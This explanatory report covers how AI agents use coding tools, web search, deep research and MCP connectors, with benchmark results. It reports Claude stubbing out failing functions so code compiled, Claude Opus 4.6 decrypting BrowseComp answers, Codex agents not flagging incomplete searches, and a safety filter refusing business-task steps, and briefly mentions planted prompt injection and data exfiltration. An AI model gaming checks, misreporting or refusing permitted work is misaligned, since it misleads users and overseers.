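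SWE-bench tests coding agents on 2,294 real problems from 12 popular Python projects. The agent gets the project's code and a user's report of what is wrong, and it succeeds if the tests for that problem pass after its changes. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) used this benchmark to test whether a model does better with commands designed for models than with an ordinary terminal. People can skim past irrelevant output, but a model has to process all of it and can be distracted by it.

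On a subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% when it had to write a fix in one go, using files that a search program had picked out. With an ordinary terminal it solved 11.0%. With the redesigned commands it solved 18.0%, or 54 tasks instead of 33, although the model itself was the same. (The paper's summary claims an improvement of 10.7 points, but that compares SWE-agent with a terminal version that didn't get a worked example.)

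Yang and colleagues gave the model a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time and a command that replaces a chosen range of lines. After each edit, the harness checks for obvious errors such as a missing bracket. It throws out a faulty edit and shows the model what was wrong, or displays the new version of the file if the edit is sound. Search commands list at most 50 results and ask for a narrower search if there are more. Output from before the last five steps shrinks to one line each. The researchers then changed these features one at a time:

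| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| No error check on edits | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0% |
| All earlier output kept in full | 15.0% |

Showing search results one by one, as many editors designed for people do, was worse than having no search commands, because the model tended to step through every match until it ran out of budget or context window. The differences are small (3 points is nine tasks), so the exact ranking of the features doesn't mean much, but the edit command clearly mattered. Even with it, 51.7% of runs on the full benchmark included at least one edit that the harness rejected. An edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, which fell to 57.2% after one rejection.

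### Newer coding tests

SWE-bench's problems and their solutions are public, so they could end up in later models' training data. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked by hand, was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which meant they could pass by remembering the answers. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

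OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra leaves SWE-bench out. Its coding results include Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents carry out tasks through a terminal, and a software engineering test called DeepSWE:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5% | 69.9% |
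| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.1% | 73.8% |

OpenAI published these figures to promote the model at the top, and each is a model's best score at any level of effort, so they may be higher than a typical user would get. Gemini 3.8 Flash comes last on one test and second on the other, so anyone choosing a coding agent from a single benchmark could easily pick the wrong one for their work.

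### Porting Bun to Rust

Bun is a program that runs and packages software written in JavaScript, the main language of websites, and people download it over 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner first wrote it in Zig, a language that requires programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, rejects many such mistakes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how copies of Claude translated all 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. This is an insider's account, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, who used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

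He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each pattern in the Zig code into Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. After a trial on 3 of the 1,448 files, he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. For each task, one copy wrote the code and two others looked for faults in it. These reviewers saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Another copy then applied the corrections.

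None of the first draft worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves. Once the program ran, they turned to Bun's existing tests. These didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so they applied equally to the old and new versions. In the first run on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23. Sumner merged the new code after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had checked that the copies hadn't skipped any.

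For most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored the output and, when something went wrong, changed the instructions instead of repairing the code himself. About two minutes into the main translation, copies of Claude were disrupting one another's unsaved work with Git commands, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some failing functions with empty stand-ins, which compiled but would have left Bun broken. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

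The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or 31 cents per line of the original. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, though nobody tested this. He reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs. In a test that packaged the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB.

The port also broke 19 things that had worked before, and the team had fixed them all by July. Most broke because some code looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One line both updated a list and checked the result. Zig always ran it, but the Rust equivalent runs only in test versions, so the list stopped updating in the released program. About 4% of the Rust code was in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler doesn't enforce all its usual memory rules. The new Bun was still a preview in July, although Anthropic had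 been shipping it inside Claude Code, its coding agent, since June. Willison (2026) found the preview's version number in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports that claim.

Porting a program suits a coding agent unusually well, because the old program already defines what the new one should do. But few projects meet all the other requirements that Gergely lists in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an article in a newsletter for software engineers: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well the project will turn out.

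### Calling tools through code

The copies of Claude working on Bun read about 78 billion tokens and wrote 690 million, or roughly 113 read for each one written. Most of what they read was text they had already processed, because the tool loop resends the whole conversation at every step. Rereading long tool results costs money and can also hurt performance, as SWE-agent's lower scores when given whole files and full histories suggest.

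Agents can avoid much of this by calling their other tools from inside a program. The developer makes the tools available as functions in the sandbox, and the model writes code that uses them. When the program calls a tool, the harness returns the result to the program, and the model receives only what the program prints.

Take the function that ranks customers by revenue, and suppose a user asks which customers bought something in every one of the past 24 months. If the company has 500 customers and each entry takes 15 tokens (invented figures), one month's list is 7,500 tokens and all 24 lists come to 180,000. A model that requests the lists one at a time also rereads the earlier ones at each step, which brings the total to 7,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 24) = 2.25 million tokens. It then has to compare 24 long lists without missing a name. Alternatively, it can write this:

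```python
# months holds the first and last day of each of the 24 months
regulars = None
for first, last in months:
    rows = get_customers_by_revenue(
        start_date=first, end_date=last, limit=500)
    names = {row["customer"] for row in rows if row["revenue_usd"] > 0}
    regulars = names if regulars is None else regulars & names
print(sorted(regulars))
```

The program makes the same 24 calls and prints only the names that appear in every list. This takes one round trip instead of 24, the model reads perhaps a few hundred tokens, and Python does the comparison exactly. Parallel calls would also avoid the extra round trips, but all 180,000 tokens would still enter the model's context.

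The drawback is that the model doesn't see the intermediate results. If a database fault leaves one month's list empty, the program will report that the company has no regular customers, whereas a model reading the lists might notice the gap. The risk is greater with action tools, since a program with a mistake in its loop can change hundreds of records before the model or the user sees any of them. The harness therefore has to apply its permission checks to every call the program makes, not only to the request to run it. Some tasks also require the model to read the data itself. For example, it generally has to read all 24 emails in a batch to decide which are complaints.

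## Live web browsing and deep research

The web is far too big to fit in a model's context, so the model has to find the few relevant pages before it can read them. Developers give it two read tools, one that searches and one that opens pages. These tools are the usual way around the knowledge cutoff, because they let the model answer from a page published this morning.

### From a question to a cited answer

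Suppose a user asks in November 2026 whether a certain museum has reopened after its renovation, and what a ticket costs. The model's training data end in June, so it has to look this up:

1. The model writes a query. It drops most of the user's wording and keeps what a relevant page would contain, such as the museum's name and "reopening 2026".
2. The search tool returns a ranked list of pages, each with a title, an address and a short extract. The model chooses one to open, in this case a newspaper article.
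3. The harness fetches the article and adds its text to the model's context, often in shortened form.
4. The model picks out the passage that bears on the question. According to the article, the museum will reopen in September.
5. The model decides whether it has enough. The article dates from May, so it only reports a plan, and it doesn't mention prices. The model searches again and finds the museum's own page, with opening hours and a ticket price.
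6. The model writes its answer and cites the page that supports each statement.

A model that stopped after step 4 might tell the user that the museum reopened in September, which nobody could have known in May. Mistakes at the other steps also carry through. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* (2026), an article about a test of search-equipped models on BBC News stories in six languages, gives three examples: a wrong name in the question, a retrieved page that lacks the needed fact, and a page in a language the model barely learned.

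A quick lookup goes through these steps once or twice, while a deep-research agent repeats them for much longer and then writes a report. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) gives a running time of 5 to 30 minutes. The agent starts with a plan and changes it as results come in. For example, if asked for the best commuter bike (one of OpenAI's sample requests), it might begin by comparing prices, learn that the user's city subsidises electric bikes, and start again with those.

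### WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an early browsing system from OpenAI, gave GPT-3 a text-only browser connected to Microsoft's Bing search engine. The model could search, follow links, scroll, go back, find a phrase on a page or quote a passage. At each step, the harness showed it a fresh summary that included the question and the text of the current page, and the model had no other memory of its earlier actions. After at most 100 actions, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

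GPT-3 couldn't use this browser's commands without training, so the researchers first trained it to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the browser. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

Imitation alone was unlikely to make the model much better than the people it copied, so the researchers also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which people chose the better of two answers. They used most of these to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score r. The scores predict which answer a person would prefer:

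**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))**

People are expected to prefer an answer 73% of the time if it scores 1 point higher than another, and 88% of the time if it scores 2 points higher. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. People preferred these to single answers from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same scores. Nakano and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that the web is unpredictable, so it helps to visit many more sites and then evaluate what was found.

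People preferred the best system's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The researchers removed citations for the Reddit comparison, but they trust that comparison less because people on that forum want original explanations and many questions get only a few hasty answers.

The quotations were meant to make WebGPT's answers easier to judge, since checking whether a passage supports a claim is much quicker than researching the claim from scratch. But judging answers this way also rewards a model for finding passages that look convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. The researchers saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept whatever a question assumed.

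### From the browsing plugin to deep research

The browser that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2023 also used Bing and cited its sources. It could send only GET requests, which fetch pages, so it could read the web but couldn't submit forms. Even fetching a page can leak information, because a web address can contain a password or other private data. For this reason, OpenAI later barred deep research from constructing its own addresses.

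Deep research, which OpenAI launched in February 2025, runs on an early version of o3 that the company trained for browsing. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the model learned through reinforcement learning to search, click, scroll, read files and combine information from many websites. Some training tasks had a known answer, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric listing what a good report should contain. Another model graded each attempt against the answer or the rubric. WebGPT's training had depended on people comparing answers. Automatic grading makes it practical to train on far more attempts, each with many steps, but a rubric can only reward what its writer thought of.

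OpenAI says this training taught the model to plan, and to backtrack when a search finds nothing useful. The company also found that the model passed more of OpenAI's internal tests when it could make more tool calls.

In February 2026 OpenAI let users connect deep research to any MCP service. Users can also interrupt the agent to redirect it, or restrict it to websites they trust. Google sells a similar product, Gemini Deep Research, and Alibaba has published an open one, Tongyi DeepResearch.

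### BrowseComp

The standard test of these agents is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI published in April 2025. The questions are hard, but their answers are short and easy to check. The answer to one is the name of a learning institution, and the clues include a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003.

According to *LakeQA* (2026), the question writers did this by starting with a fact and adding clues until only that fact fitted. Anyone with a candidate institution can check those two dates fairly quickly, but the clues are of little help in finding one, because thousands of institutions held a graduation ceremony in 2003. The writers also tried up to five simple searches to make sure that none revealed the answer. If another person could solve the question within ten minutes, they made it harder.

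OpenAI kept only questions that existing systems had failed when it built the BrowseComp benchmark. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) lists these systems as ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of deep research. ChatGPT's low scores from that period therefore partly reflect how OpenAI chose the questions. Wizwand's compilation of results, *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, lists scores of 51.5% for the finished version of deep research and 68.9% for ChatGPT agent.

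By September 2026, leading models were above 90%. OpenAI reported 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. The highest score in LLM Reference's *BrowseComp*, another compilation, is 92.1%, which the Chinese company Moonshot appears to have reported for its own model in October. Steel.dev, which also tracks agents' scores, ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first with 92.2%. That is 1.8 points higher than OpenAI reported for the same model, while Astra and Opus 5 are only 0.7 points apart, so it isn't possible to tell which model is best.

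### Access to search and skill at searching

Giving a model a search tool does little if the model doesn't use it well. BrowseComp can't show this cleanly, because the live web changes and different agents use different search engines. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, removed both problems by building a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. It contains the evidence for 830 BrowseComp questions, which people verified by hand, along with many misleading documents on related subjects. These results are for models that all used the same search program:

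| Model | Searches per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.9 | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.7 | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10.2 | 36.1% |
| o3 | 24.0 | 63.5% |
| GPT-5 | 21.7 | 70.1% |

Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average, despite instructions to use the search tool. When the researchers gave the models the right documents, Qwen3-32B answered 83.3% of the questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 93.5%, so their low scores without this help came mostly from failing to find the documents.

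Stronger models differ from weaker ones in more than how they search, but Chen and colleagues also tested a single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, at different settings for how much it reasons before acting. From the lowest setting to the highest, its average number of searches per question rose from 1.9 to 23.9, and the share of questions it answered correctly rose from 13.4% to 34.6%.

The search program matters too. GPT-5 scored 70.1% with the one in the table, which compares meanings, but 55.9% with an older one that mostly matches words, even though it searched slightly more often with the older one. GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could open whole documents instead of seeing only the beginning of each.

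Small models are harder to train to search well. *CAFE* (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model two stages of search training, and the model's score on the same benchmark rose from 4.4% to 7.7%.

### Searching or remembering

A model can also score well on BrowseComp because it already knows the answers. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested several models without any tools and gave them four attempts at each BrowseComp question. MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of the questions right at least once, and the lowest-scoring model got about 20%. A model that has read enough about the world can guess a likely answer from the clues and use the web only to confirm it, even if it has never seen the test itself.

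The researchers then wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days, such as software flaws, sports results and earthquakes. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, they did much worse than on BrowseComp:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% |
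| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |

Nine of the eleven models in the study scored 27 to 36 points lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score, but it lost only 14 points and ranked above five other models on the new questions. To check whether the new questions were harder, the researchers had people try both sets. The participants solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time.

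This makes the scores above 90% much weaker evidence of search skill. *LiveBrowseComp* didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, which may well search better than the models in the table. But they are newer, so they probably know more of the answers in advance. For users, questions about recent and obscure facts matter most, because a model can't answer them from memory.

### Leaked answers

An agent with web access may also come across the answers to the test it is taking. OpenAI found that answers to GAIA, a set of practical questions for AI assistants, were widely available online, and it blocked several sites when testing deep research. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), BrowseComp answers have leaked through academic papers, blog posts and discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In some cases, Claude Opus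 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured leaks on six medical tests. They distinguish search results that only point to a test's files or to exam sites, pages with the question, and pages with both the question and its answer. They mainly studied Tongyi DeepResearch because its records show every search it makes. On MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, the agent found a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. On another test, MedQA, Google's commercial agent opened such pages for 60 of 100 sampled questions.

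Leaks inflate the benefit of search, but they don't explain most of it. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raise scores by up to 4%. On MedMCQA, Tongyi DeepResearch scored 72.5% without web search and 87.3% with it. It got 97.5% right when it had found the answer and 84.4% when it had only seen links to test material. If leaks added that 13-point difference on a quarter of the questions, they account for roughly 3 of the 15 points that search added. This estimate assumes that the leaked questions were as hard as the others.

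Researchers can prevent leaks by keeping test questions private or by using a fixed collection of documents, as Chen and colleagues did. But a fixed collection doesn't help if the model learned the answer in training.

### Citations, sources and omissions

A citation lets the reader check a claim, but it may also make a wrong claim look more trustworthy. Chen and colleagues told the models to cite their sources, then compared the citations with the documents that people had verified as evidence. With the better search program, 91.8% of o3's citations were among the verified documents, compared with 83.4% for GPT-5, about 59% for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, and 20% for Qwen3-32B. GPT-5 also failed to cite more than a third of the verified documents.

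A citation that isn't on the list could still be a good one, since other documents may support the same claim. The study also didn't check whether listed citations support the sentences they're attached to, and some may not. These models date from mid-2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current products cite.

The cited page itself may be wrong. When asked in one test whether a wish made in a dream would succeed, WebGPT replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought", because it had relied on an unreliable website. OpenAI warned at the launch of deep research that the agent could have trouble telling authoritative information from rumours and often failed to convey its uncertainty. Users can now restrict searches to trusted sites, which helps with unreliable sources if they know which sites to trust. Some pages also contain instructions planted to take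 control of an agent.

It is harder to notice what a report leaves out. A lawyer may need every relevant case, and a citation check can't reveal the ones that an agent never found. Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, tested this on ten document collections from law, medicine, programming and fact-checking. The measure was F1, which combines the share of an agent's results that are relevant (precision, P) with the share of all relevant items that it found (recall, R):

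**F1 = 2PR / (P + R)**

For example, if a collection contains 100 relevant cases and an agent returns 55 cases, 50 of them relevant, its precision is 91%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 64.5%. The best agent in the study, which used Claude Opus 5.5, scored 64.4%. Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rarely reported that their results might be incomplete, even when they had looked at less than half of the collection. These tests used fixed collections, and a complete search of the open web is presumably harder.

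### When searching makes an answer worse

Search can also make a model's answers worse. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate statistics such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. In a preliminary experiment, they compared the same models' estimates with and without up to five web searches per question. Search produced the better estimate only 39.8% of the time. If search made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about 9 times in 1,000 (p = 0.009).

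The damage varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's typical error rose by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%, while Gemini 3 Flash's did not change significantly. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but that drop is based on only 32 questions and could easily be due to chance.

Hobor and colleagues conclude that search disrupts models that already have strong knowledge and modestly helps those with gaps. This is plausible because the researchers had calculated the figures their questions asked for from raw survey data, and no published source states them directly. A search could at best find a similar figure, such as one for another year or age group.

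Suppose the true figure is 40%, and a search turns up 25% for a different age group. A well-informed model that would have said 38% now settles halfway between the two, at 31.5%, and its error grows from 2 points to 8.5. A badly informed model that would have said 10% moves to 17.5%, and its error shrinks from 30 points to 22.5. The same page hurts one model and helps the other. (All these numbers are invented.)

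The experiment is too small to settle the matter. It used 25 questions from each of four datasets, and every model ran at its lowest reasoning effort, which probably made it less likely to detect that a figure didn't match the question. The paper's method lists six models with web search, but its results cover four. Its explanation also fits Gemini 3 Pro better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main part of the study, Sonnet's typical error at low effort was 79.6% of the true value, compared with 70.6% for GPT-5.2, which suggests that Sonnet was no better informed.

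*LiveBrowseComp* provides stronger evidence that fruitless searching makes models less accurate. The researchers removed every document that supported the right answers from the BrowseComp-Plus collection, so the models' searches returned only irrelevant or misleading documents. Without tools, the models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts. When they searched this collection, the average fell to 6.2%. All six models got worse. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, so it must have missed many questions that it would have answered correctly without searching.

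Models can find the right document and still give a poor answer. With the full collection, the four models whose searches the researchers traced used supporting evidence less than a third of the time after retrieving it. More than half of their queries were based on guesses rather than anything they had read, and after a failed search they often just reworded the query.

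## Connectors to email, documents and business software

When a user asks a model to "reply to the supplier about the late invoice," only the user's inbox shows which supplier and invoice they mean, so searching the web doesn't help. A connector, which is a link to the user's account in another service such as email or file storage, lets the model look up this private information itself, including who the user deals with, what they have agreed to and what arrived that morning.

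### From the inbox to a reply

Before the model can search anything, the user has to authorise the connector. The assistant typically sends them to the email provider's sign-in page, which lists the permissions requested. If the user agrees, the provider issues an access token, a string of characters that the connector attaches to later requests. The assistant never receives the password, and the token covers only the listed permissions. The user then does the same for their file storage.

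In this invented example, the model searches the mailbox for "invoice overdue" and finds a complaint from a paper supplier. The supplier says an invoice dated 1 October was due after 30 days, on 31 October. The model then searches the user's files and finds the contract, which allows 60 days. The invoice therefore isn't due until 30 November, and an apology would be a mistake. A spreadsheet shows that the user's company plans to pay on 27 November.

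So far the model has only read. It can also write its reply in the chat without changing anything in the user's accounts. If it saves the reply as a draft in the mailbox, it has begun to act, though the user can easily delete it. Sending is a much bigger step, because the supplier may treat "we will pay on 27 November" as a promise.

A service may offer drafting and sending only as a single permission, so the user can't allow drafting alone. The harness then has to hold the email until the user approves it. Approval works only if the user knows enough to judge the reply, and someone who has forgotten the 60-day term may well approve the apology.

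### One standard for many assistants

Developers used to write a separate integration for each pair of assistant and service. If there were 5 assistants and 200 services, that would take 5 × 200 = 1,000 integrations. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, replaces these with a common format. Developers add support for the format once per assistant and build one MCP server per service, so the same connections would take 5 + 200 = 205 pieces of software.

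This only works if rival companies adopt the same format, and they have. AI Productivity's *MCP Hits 97 Million SDK Downloads as Security Gaps Loom* reports that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all support MCP, and that Anthropic gave the specification away in December 2025. It now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the non-profit Linux Foundation that also looks after projects from OpenAI and the payments company Block, according to S5 Labs' *MCP Hits 97 Million Monthly Installs* (2026). The 97 million in both titles is the number of installations of the software kits developers use to build with MCP, not the number of users.

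### Hosts, clients and servers

*Architecture* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude's desktop app, and it acts as the harness. A server offers the tools of a particular service. The host creates a separate client program for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server. For the invoice request, the host would run one client for the mail server and another for the file server.

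Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a standard way for one program to ask another to run something. A client first sends a tools/list request, and the server returns each tool's name, description and inputs, much as in function calling. The host can then put these into the model's context. When the model writes a call, the client passes it on in a message like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
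  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_mail",
    "arguments": {"query": "invoice overdue"}
  }
}
```

The server runs the search and sends back the result with the same id, so the client can match it to the request. In the current specification, dated 28 July 2026, every request also carries the protocol version and a list of the features the client supports. That makes MCP stateless, meaning that a server can handle a request without information from earlier ones. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2025) had described MCP as a stateful session protocol, in which the client and server set up a connection and keep track of it. The new design should make a popular server easier to spread over many machines, since any of them can answer any request.

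A server may need more information to complete a request. If the file server finds two contracts with the same supplier, for example, it can reply that it needs input. The client then gets an answer through the host and resends the original request with the answer included.

The service limits what an MCP call's access token can do, and the host separately decides which servers to connect and when to ask the user for consent. The specification makes the host responsible for enforcing consent, but the protocol doesn't specify how an application uses its model or manages the information it receives, so the host's checks depend on whoever builds it, as with function calling. Under the specification, hosts should also not trust a server's description of its own tools unless they have verified the server, because a tool described as read-only could do something else.

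The host also keeps servers separate. The mail server receives the search for "invoice overdue" but not the rest of the conversation or the files. The model has access to all of it and can copy the contract from one service into an email sent through another. It needs this ability to reply to a supplier, but attackers can exploit it to steal data by planting instructions in a message.

### What developers install

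Developers publish many MCP servers openly, so researchers can count the tools these servers give agents. Stein's study for the UK's AI Security Institute began with 73,338 possible servers from GitHub and Smithery, an MCP directory. Removing duplicates, unpopular entries and pages that weren't servers left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools by what they do. As a check, fourteen people with degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action.

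| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% | 65% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 46 | over 1,200 |

The first two rows cover the 16 months from November 2024 to February 2026, and the payments row covers January 2025 to January 2026. A general-purpose tool works in an open environment such as the web, while a narrow one might reach only one company's database. About 95% of downloads of general-purpose tools were of tools that can act, so the growth in action tools has come largely from browser and computer control, where a service's own permissions limit the agent less. Many of the payment servers handle cryptocurrency, whose transactions can be impossible to reverse.

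The institute's blog post about the study gives the starting share of action tools as 24%, not the paper's 27%. Neither explains the difference. The post probably uses an earlier version of the data, because other figures in it stop in January 2026, while the paper's continue to February, by which time it counts 1,578 payment servers.

Downloads are a rough substitute for use. They record installations, so a developer who installs a server on ten temporary machines counts ten times, while a user who switches on a ready-made connector in Claude doesn't count at all. Download figures were available for only 3,854 of the servers. The study also counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a mail server has nine tools that read and one that sends, each download adds nine perception tools and one action tool to the count, whatever the user does with them. The share of action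 tools could therefore rise because popular servers added more of them, even if agents behaved as before.

Downloads were also concentrated in a few servers, with 13 accounting for 79.3% of downloads on NPM, one of the two download sites in the study. About 92% of all downloads were of tools for computing and mathematical work, compared with 1.1% for office and administrative work. The rise in action tools is therefore good evidence of what programmers install, but very weak evidence of how often assistants email suppliers. The growth in payment servers also doesn't show how many payments agents have made.

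### Too many tools

A common standard makes it easy to connect an assistant to more tools than its model can handle. Zapier, a company that links business applications, offers 30,000 tools, according to Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*. If each description took, say, 100 tokens, the full list would be 3 million tokens, about three times GPT-4.1's context window. Even a list that fits adds to the cost of every step.

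Models also make worse choices when the list of tools is long. OpenAI has advised developers to aim for fewer than 20 functions at a time, and Microsoft cites a study in which a large set of tools reduced some models' performance by up to 85%. When Microsoft's researchers examined 1,470 MCP servers in 2025, most had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256 and the next ten had more than 100 each.

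Some of the problems the researchers found appear only when servers are combined. They counted 775 tools that shared a name with another, including 32 called "search". If an assistant has connected to two of these, a call to "search" is ambiguous. Claude Code avoids this by adding a unique label to each name, but the labels don't help the model choose between three real tools named "web_search", "search_web" and "websearch".

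Results can also be too long for a model's context window. Half the tools the researchers tested returned 98 tokens or fewer, but one averaged 557,766, more than GPT-5's context window of 400,000. Error messages were often useless. One academic search tool returned "Please retry with 0 or fewer IDs." MCP has a flag that marks a result as an error, but many servers don't set it. GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of 5,983 results without the flag, or 59%, as errors. GPT-4.1 also planned the test calls, some of which may have been faulty, so ordinary use probably produces fewer errors.

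Microsoft calls the wider problem tool-space interference, in which tools that work well alone make the whole system slower or less reliable when combined. In its example, an agent system can reach GitHub through a browser, a terminal or an MCP server. If the system switches to another version of a project in the browser, the terminal stays on the old one, and logging in through the MCP server doesn't log it in through the browser. The model has to choose a route at every step and keep track of what it has changed through each one.

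The survey didn't fully test many of the most popular servers, because they require a login. Its figures for how many tools models can handle are probably too low now, since models have improved since 2025, but identical names are still ambiguous even to a better model.

Hosts can shorten the list by letting the model search for tools. The model starts with a search tool and few others. When it needs to send an email, it searches for "send email", and the host adds the descriptions of the closest matches to its context. Some programs instead group their tools so that the model or the user can turn on a category at once. Searching takes an extra round trip, and the model can't use a tool that the search misses. A keyword search for "invoice", for example, might miss a tool whose description only mentions bills.

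### AutomationBench

Business tasks usually involve several applications and some company rules. In *AutomationBench*, Shepard and Salimans (2026) say that earlier tests seldom required an agent to handle both and also find the right tools. They built a test that does, based on patterns in the work that Zapier's customers automate. It simulates 47 business applications, with tasks in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. The agent has one tool that searches descriptions of about 500 kinds of request that the applications accept and returns the five best matches, and another that sends a request.

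In an example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent has to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The records contain three customers with nearly the same name. One spreadsheet gives an old exchange rate of 1.10 dollars to the euro and a newer one of 1.30, so the deal is worth €120,000 × 1.30 = $156,000. Another spreadsheet has two entries for Meridian's tier, and the newer one lists it as an enterprise account. An email that the request doesn't mention contains the rule for whom to notify. The executive team should be told about enterprise deals, and so should the support team if the customer has a serious problem open. Meridian has such a problem, but it is filed under the name of its parent company.

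Like τ-bench, the benchmark checks the data the agent leaves behind, but it ignores what the agent says. This task has six checks: the right deal must be marked as won, two teams must have received the correct details, and three other teams must have received nothing. The last three checks prevent an agent from passing by emailing everyone. If any check fails, the agent gets no credit for the task.

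When the benchmark appeared in April 2026, the best score was 9.9%, according to Mostly Serious' *What AutomationBench Says About AI Work* (2026). OpenAI published these figures with GPT-6 Astra in September:

| Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17.4% |

Claude Fable 5.1's 31.4% is the combined result of two models, because its safety filter refused some steps and Claude Opus 5 stepped in on about 40% of the tasks. Wade Foster of Zapier gave GPT-5.6 Sol's score as 28.8%, in a post that eChai Ventures republished. If he is right, Astra improved on it by 12.6 points rather than the 23.3 points in OpenAI's table. Neither source explains the difference. Both give Astra's score as 41.4%, which Foster called the highest Zapier had recorded.

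By late November the top score on Zapier's leaderboard had risen to 56.3%, at $1.69 per task. The second-place entry scored 54.3% at $0.88 per task, so a company might prefer it. Google's Gemini 4 models led in five of the six business areas. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led in the sixth, human resources, where it completed 43.3% of the tasks.

### Partly finished work

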